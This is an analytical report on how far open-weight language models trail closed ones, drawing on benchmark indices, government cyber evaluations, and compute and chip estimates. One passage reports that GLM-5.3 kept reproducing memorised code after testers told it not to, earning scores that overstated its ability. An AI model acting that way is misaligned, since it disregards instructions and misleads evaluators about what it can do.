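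In a series dated 3 December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used the Progress Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

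By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until one arrives, then usually drops. Release day is therefore a low point in each cycle, and a daily average such as Epoch AI's will tend to be higher than the release-day lag. A new closed model does not add to the lag of an open-weight model that is already behind. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368 on 3 December, increased Kimi's gap in points but not in days.

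Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, two days more than at its release. The older figures, all measured at release, are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. These are selected major releases and show no steady trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's.

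The measured lag also depends heavily on the rule used to calculate it. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in Raschka's series but level with the frontier in Epoch AI's. Raschka measures from the date a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, so an open-weight model that exactly tied a closed model that had led for a year would be a year behind. Epoch AI's daily method measures from the last date on which the best closed model scored no higher than the open-weight model, so the same model would have no lag. Such a case is plausible, since GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release.

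The choice of tests can matter even more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a lag of 2.2 months, the smallest on record, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, where it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. On the ECI, the same model scored 149.7, just under the 150 that GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier. Even if those two scores are treated as a tie, the lag is more than five months, because Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of both by November 2025. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index and almost seven on the ECI.

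Part of the reason may be that the Intelligence Index leans towards coding and office tasks, where followers have concentrated their effort, while the ECI includes more unusual tests. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind.

### Catch-up times by generation

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that each benchmark suits only the models of its time. The firm therefore divided the history of language models into three eras and chose about four tests for each, instead of using a single long-running scale. It ran most of the tests itself, set the best score on each test to 100 and averaged the results. It then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era.

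In the early era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The first open-weight model to come near it, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024, scoring 86. OpenAI began the reasoning era that September with o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Claude Opus 4.5 began the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

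Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. This conclusion rests on only three eras and on a choice of starting model for each. In the third era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than half. Some forecasters extend the falling lag to zero, but this series is too short to support that.

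The measure is also less demanding than the others because it only requires matching an era's first model. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Developers can match an era's first model sooner while remaining just as far behind the newest one, particularly when the leaders release more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the early era.

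Their results for R1 differ sharply from Raschka's. His figures show that R1 matched o1-preview on the day R1 was released, while they count the gap as closed only with the updated version in May, about twice as long after o1-preview's release. Since both used sensible tests, their disagreement is a good reason to distrust any lag given to the nearest week.

### How 3% can be six months

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 3.3%. The figure comes from the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, producing ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 and GLM-5, the best open-weight model, had 1,454. The 49-point difference is 3.3% of 1,503. In August 2024, the gap was 7 points, or 0.5%.

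Expressing a gap in chess-style ratings as a percentage means very little, because the zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 2% without changing any model's chance of winning. Under the standard formula, a 49-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 57% of the time. *General capability* makes the wider point that such ratings indicate the chance of beating others but don't translate into anything else.

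The same data can be used to estimate the gap in months. The top American rating rose 98 points in 13 months, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026. At that pace, 49 points take six and a half months. Stanford HAI describes the gap between American and Chinese models, which is 39 points or 2.7%, as having "effectively closed". At the same pace, 39 points take about five months.

The same comparison on other indices shows that percentages are a poor guide to the lag in time. The last column gives the open-weight model's lag behind the first closed model to reach the same score. For the Arena, it gives the estimate based on the pace of progress instead.

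| Index and date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | GLM-5, 1,454 | 49 | 3.3 | about 6.5 |
| ECI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | GLM-5.2, 152.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | 31 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Intelligence Index, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 | 15.0 | 3.4 |

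The two smallest percentages go with the two longest lags. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. In Raschka's series, the same model is 95 days behind.

Scores on individual tests can mislead in the same way, because the same gap in capability produces different gaps in score depending on the test's difficulty. In June 2026 the leading open and closed models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro, had ECI scores of 152.7 and 161.3, a gap of 8.6 points. Under the ECI formula with a slope of 0.21, they should score 99.2% and 99.9% on an easy test of difficulty 130, so they would look equal. They should score 82% and 97% on a test of difficulty 145.4, and about 3% and 14% on a hard test of difficulty 170, where the closed model would appear to be five times as good.

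An index reduces this problem by giving little weight to saturated tests, where scores cluster near the top. It still needs enough hard tests to measure the leaders. In August 2026, datamager estimated that only two of the tests then in the Intelligence Index had a difficulty above the best model's capability. With so few hard tests, the frontier's apparent lead depends on a few results.

Later results can also change the measured gap between two existing models. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, both released in April, grew from 7.8 points in Epoch AI's May figures to 9.9 in its August figures.

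### What public scores leave out

Lags measured from release dates can understate a frontier developer's lead by months, because developers don't release models as soon as they finish training them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. Followers delay releases too, so the error is the difference between the two delays. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower 30, the real lag is 84 days longer than the measured one, so a measured lag of 64 days would become 148.

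Developers can also tune to a public benchmark without training on its actual questions. They can build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and apply reinforcement learning to them, which raises the score more than general ability. This makes lags look too short only if followers do it more than leaders. Epoch AI reports evidence that followers do. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and lags are longer on hidden tests.

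Lambert also presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, but calls it naive to attribute their success to that. He considers their models strong, and says that a market for training tasks helps them keep up. The leading American labs pay very large sums for new tasks, and followers later buy similar ones at a steep discount. This works as long as the benchmarks cover tasks that are for sale. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more as the frontier developers move into accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private and good public tests are scarce.

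Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can also raise their Arena ratings by testing model variants privately and training on Arena-style conversations. The ratings differ from the ECI on which developers are close to the frontier. In March 2026, xAI stood second on the Arena, 8 points behind Anthropic. But its Grok 4.3 Beta, from the following month, scored 148.9 on the ECI, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

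Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the agentic era. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it but largely, they write, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

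## Lags measured on hidden tests and long tasks

Hidden tests can check whether practice for public benchmarks makes the followers' lag look shorter than it is. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, ran such a check on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the estimated lag rose from about two months to about eight.

In DeepSeek's own tests, its open-weight model V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

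### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine are hidden. One is PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of secret checks that the new version passes. The other is a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, labelled "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them.

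| Benchmark | Domain | Hidden? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
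| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro was only six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench it was 34 points behind.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more revealing because DeepSeek had claimed to match that model. V4 Pro trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests, V4 Pro led on four and trailed by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. Those six results alone would have supported DeepSeek's claim that the two models were about equal. The difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag therefore depends on three tests that did not appear in DeepSeek's own report.

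V4 Pro did as badly on CTF-Archive, a public collection of 285 security puzzles, as on the hidden tests, so secrecy can't fully explain its poor results. DeepSeek may have put less effort into that kind of task.

### From scores to months

To combine the tests, CAISI uses a simpler form of item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

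p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. For the V4 Pro estimate, CAISI fitted both to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. Epoch AI's index gives each benchmark a slope. CAISI models individual questions without a slope, so it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

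CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of answering a question, its odds are 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds on the same question are about 0.28 to 1, which is a chance of about 22%.

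That is a much larger difference than any in the table, apart from one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 got everything right. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the scores of 79% and 46% are only about a fourfold difference in odds. The differences in the table are smaller because most tests include questions that both models nearly always solve and questions that neither can solve. Those questions add little to the difference between the total scores, however far apart the models are on the other questions.

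Finding the American model with the same ability then gives the lag in months. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier had risen some 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Statistical noise therefore matters much less than the choice of tests, which can change the lag by months.

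The climb was also uneven. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, so more than half of the 460 points came in the next two or three months. V4 Pro had matched a level from well before that jump, so its eight-month lag doesn't show how long a follower would need to make the jump too.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the GLM models

CAISI's earlier work had shown the same split between answering questions and carrying out tasks. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

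Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, CAISI measured 89.3% for Kimi and 89.8% for GPT-5, and Kimi was slightly ahead on one of two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a set of security tasks, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Even gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released in August, scored 49.5%. CAISI gave no lag in months, and described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber security. That description seems a little ungenerous, since Kimi scored 50.5% on the other cyber test, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1.

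The lags were shorter for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model close to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and close to Opus 4.6 in cyber security, a lag of about four months.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro, which came out two months earlier and scored 43.8% in the same table. On GPQA-Diamond, however, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8, with 91.4% to 90.9%.

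CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, but CAISI had changed its tests in between. The 15 benchmarks behind the June estimate, which was for GLM-5.2, cover cyber security, software, science and mathematics. They leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and this may account for some of the improvement.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2, only for cyber security. It published its findings on 17 September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber security work and estimated a lag of around four months.

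### Objections to CAISI's tests

The V4 Pro result drew criticism soon after it came out. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large gap in points to CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They object that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive and estimated the rest, that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

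These complaints are more serious because CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and cyber security and abstract reasoning had only one current test each. The three disputed tests carry half the weight among the nine that V4 Pro took.

The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 matters little. A reader of *How far behind are open models?*, the analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, compared CAISI's scores with the official ones. CAISI gave 63% to Opus 4.6 and 79% to GPT-5.5, both closed models, while the official scores were about six points higher, at about 69% and 85%. CAISI's scoring would have to have lowered V4 Pro's score by far more than that to explain its deficit.

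Any choice of weights is a judgement, and dropping the three tests would give more influence to mathematics contests on which every model scores above 90%. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. The best reply to the criticism is that Epoch AI's index, which Brand and Lambert prefer, also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5. On that index, the general lag has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

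Brand and Lambert's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that CAISI runs every model in the same plain harness with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in elaborate harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A plain harness can make models look much weaker than they are. Brand and Lambert point out that Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, has already moved from Zig to Rust, with a million lines of changes, even though low scores on tests like PortBench suggest that AI can't yet move a large program to another language.

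A common harness is fair in the sense that it handicaps every model, but it is unclear whether it favours open or closed ones. Closed models might gain more from their own harnesses, since their developers build the model and harness together. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than such tests suggest, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

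Test set-up can affect scores substantially. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model on any of these tests.

CAISI also has a reason to find Chinese models inferior. The US government's AI Action Plan directs the agency to evaluate them, and when it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

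Not all of CAISI's findings favor American models, though. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It estimated that GLM-5.3 lags by four months in cyber security, which is shorter than Epoch AI's independent estimate. A government worried about misuse also has a reason to find open-weight models alarmingly good, so the direction of any bias is unclear. PortBench remains the weak point because outsiders can't check a benchmark that is kept secret to prevent developers from training on it.

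### Private tests against public ones

A larger comparison of hidden and public tests had a similar result. *How far behind are open models?* measured about 110 gaps across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. In spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. This trend is probably real, since the two groups share no benchmarks.

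An earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found something similar using WeirdML, one of the private tests. R1 took about four months to match o1-preview on several tests, but on WeirdML neither R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months.

Several flaws could make the lag measured on private tests look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing. Those companies sometimes set a model up badly, which reduces its quality in ways that can be hard to notice. This would lower the scores of open-weight models but not closed ones.

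Leakage also favours closed models, because evaluators have to send test questions to the developer's servers. They have sent ARC-AGI puzzles to commercial services this way. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. If either advantage raised a closed model's score, the model would appear to have reached a given level earlier than it did, and the lag would look longer than it is.

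Luck is a subtler source of bias. The first model to pass a mark has often had a slightly lucky run, and closed models get more chances at an early lucky pass because evaluators usually test more of them than open models.

The hosting problem is probably not decisive, because CAISI avoided it and still found a lag of eight months. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro's weights, ran them on rented servers under its own control, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

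The private and public tests also differ in who ran them. A single organisation ran each private test, while four of the nine public ones rely heavily on scores submitted by developers or other contributors. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight result that counted came from a developer's own report. Generous self-testing may therefore explain part of why the lag is shorter on public tests, even if no developer trained a model on the questions.

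The tests also differ in subject. The analysis found the longest lags in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so those lags could be due to the subject, the secrecy or both. CTF-Archive suggests that the subject has an effect of its own. The safest reading is that followers do worse on tasks they haven't trained for, and that private tests are one way to find such tasks.

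Even private tests resemble the tasks developers train on, because developers and benchmark makers both prefer tasks that a computer can check automatically. *How far behind are open models?* speculates, without measurements, that the lag is even longer in everyday work, partly because the big closed developers learn from many more business customers.

### Long tasks in cyber security

Long tasks can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. Most of the careful comparisons concern cyber security, because governments worry about misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each measure one skill, at levels from novice to expert. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole operation alone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

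AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives results from July. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, and this held at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

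That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it does DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a long task, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven months.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges, and a model's progress through one doesn't show why it stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan. The distinction matters for general capability because only trouble with long plans would be likely to affect long tasks in other fields. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

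Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further that same month, reaching step 17 of The Last Ones on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on it, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot's model was available at the time, and Kimi K3's place on their overall cyber scale depends on ExploitBench alone. They did not give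 the lag in months.

By contrast, public indices of general capability put Kimi K3 only about three months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference, if Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's outputs in other subjects.

AISI had warned in July that it couldn't use its figures to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December it could mostly answer that question. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5, from June 2026, represents the closed frontier at that time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held"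 since July.

On one of the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full task in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 40% one. Neither model completed the hardest range, so that range doesn't show which is better either. But the result makes it unlikely that the April jump was beyond the reach of open-weight developers.

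Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3, which came between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, differ by two or three months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber security. CAISI estimated about four months. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, while six or seven months is before either model. The estimates therefore disagree partly about whether GLM-5.3 had matched the jump that came with those models.

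Other tests of GLM-5.3 don't settle how long the lag is. AsiaOne reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, which would favour the shorter lag. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but the scenarios weren't identical.

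Irregular also noticed that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to. It reached correct answers this way without showing the ability the testers wanted to measure. A model's score can overstate its ability even on a new test if the answers overlap with code the model has already seen.

### Long tasks outside cyber security

There is less evidence on other long tasks. METR has measured the time horizons of few recent Chinese models. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* gives METR's result for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025. Kimi finished half of the tasks that take a person 58 minutes, and 80% of those that take 15 minutes. This matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, so the lag was about nine months. METR has since changed its method, and the open-weight models of 2026 are much stronger.

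Public tests of agents give shorter lags. The two catch-up times Cloutier and colleagues measured for the latest era, 4.8 and 6 months, came from tests of coding, research and customer-service work. Amazon's hidden set of very long tasks suggests a longer lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far below Claude Fable 5.2 on it, although it equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The two results are compatible because Amazon compared Kimi with a closed model from November, while AISI compared it with one from June. Without scores for older closed models on Amazon's tasks, nobody can convert the gap there into months.

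### Whether the catch-up is general

Open-weight models have followed closed models upward even on a benchmark that few developers are likely to have trained for. This suggests that their progress isn't limited to areas where developers concentrate their effort, such as coding and mathematics. The benchmark, from Epoch AI, tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Because scores rose so fast, a seven-month lag can mean a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

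| What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed abilities, private tests | Best in spring 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Mixed abilities, public tests | Best in spring 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Five domains combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Four domains combined | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Length of task | Kimi K2, November 2025 | 9 | METR |
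| Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 | AISI |
| Better-defended simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 | AISI |
| Cyber security index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Lee and Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Best in September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models have followed the frontier in every domain here, which is good evidence that they are catching up on more than a few popular benchmarks. If their developers had only learned to pass popular tests, the lags on furniture tasks, hidden puzzles and simulated networks would probably be much longer. Most of the measured lags are under ten months, and those on cyber ranges have held steady or shrunk while the tasks got harder.

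The lag varies by domain, however. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was only one or two points behind the best closed models on school mathematics, and four to nine points behind on science questions. It was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on a long one. On PortBench it scored well below a model from February. A model matches an earlier frontier model's general capability only when it can do nearly everything the earlier model could, so the domains where it lags most are a better guide than those where it lags least. By that standard, the lag in mid-2026 was more like six to nine months than four.

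The mathematics tests can no longer measure a lag. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on CAISI's three contests and beat Mythos Preview on one of them. The contest problems are written for strong school pupils, so the scores don't show whether the two models would be equally good at research mathematics, where the frontier developers have made their most remarkable progress.

The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since January 2025 on private tests, but AISI found that in cyber security it shrank between 2025 and July 2026 and then held steady. The findings differ partly because the private-test analysis came before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all of which did better than V4 Pro on AISI's long tasks or matched a stronger closed model. AISI cautions against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities,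 and nobody has yet published an equally careful series for another kind of long task.

The tests also cover few domains and lean heavily towards code, security and problems with a single right answer, because testers can mark these automatically. None of the government evaluations covers legal work, medicine, accounting or running a long research project. Lambert expects open-weight developers to struggle most in these areas, but this has not yet been tested.

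## Compute, chips and money

A developer six to nine months behind the frontier might have nearly as much compute as the leaders, or a tenth as much and excellent methods. Nobody can tell which from test scores. Company accounts, chip sales and satellite photographs of data centres are better evidence, but all are patchy, and most of the detailed figures concern China.

### What the developers spend

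In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI.

AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to find out which designs and data work before they commit to a final run. News reports usually give the cost of the final run alone, which leaves out most of the spending. A start-up may be able to afford one large run but lack the compute for the experiments that would make it worthwhile.

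Z.ai went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, before any other major Chinese AI developer. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. That is far too little to pay for frontier training, but the company could raise much more by selling shares. Its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to about $65 billion in mid-July. Selling new shares worth a tenth of that would raise $6.5 billion, roughly the estimated cost of one of China's largest AI data centres. For Z.ai at least, chips are probably now harder to get than money.

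Alibaba has much more to spend. It plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 and the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in a single year.

Three of those four American companies are non-frontier developers. A large budget doesn't guarantee a place near the frontier. Amazon and Meta have more to spend than any Chinese start-up, yet Amazon's Ergo was much further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

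### The gap in training compute

Unlike budgets, which cover everything a company does, training compute is specific to a model. The tenfold gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is a single case. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown over time, though not dramatically. He found much the same for the gap between closed and open-weight models.

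The largest training runs don't always produce the best models, so this series is a rough guide to capability. Ho suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and probably ByteDance's Doubao Pro, got relatively little capability from the compute they used. Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, because developers made unusually large gains in efficiency as they learned to build them.

Ho tentatively guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed, which would help explain why the lag had stayed fairly steady. He did not expect the gap to narrow much over the next two or three years, and he thought it might widen as American companies finished data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie of Z.ai had already suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

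### Huawei's chips

American export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, and the main domestic substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Because each Ascend is much weaker, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% allowing for the margins of error. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives the same estimate as a 25-fold difference.

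The Hudson Institute cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which puts Huawei's production in 2026 at only 1% to 2% of American production. That is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the range is 155,000 to 400,000, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. By either estimate, a developer that relied on Huawei's chips would have very little compute.

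Manufacturing is part of the problem. Export controls stop SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC of Taiwan uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

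The more urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without HBM, the processor often sits idle. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows that little of this memory comes from Chinese factories.

| Memory in the chip | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
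| Samsung HBM from a stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's stockpile of foreign-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could help, but even if smuggled HBM were ten times domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei's output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

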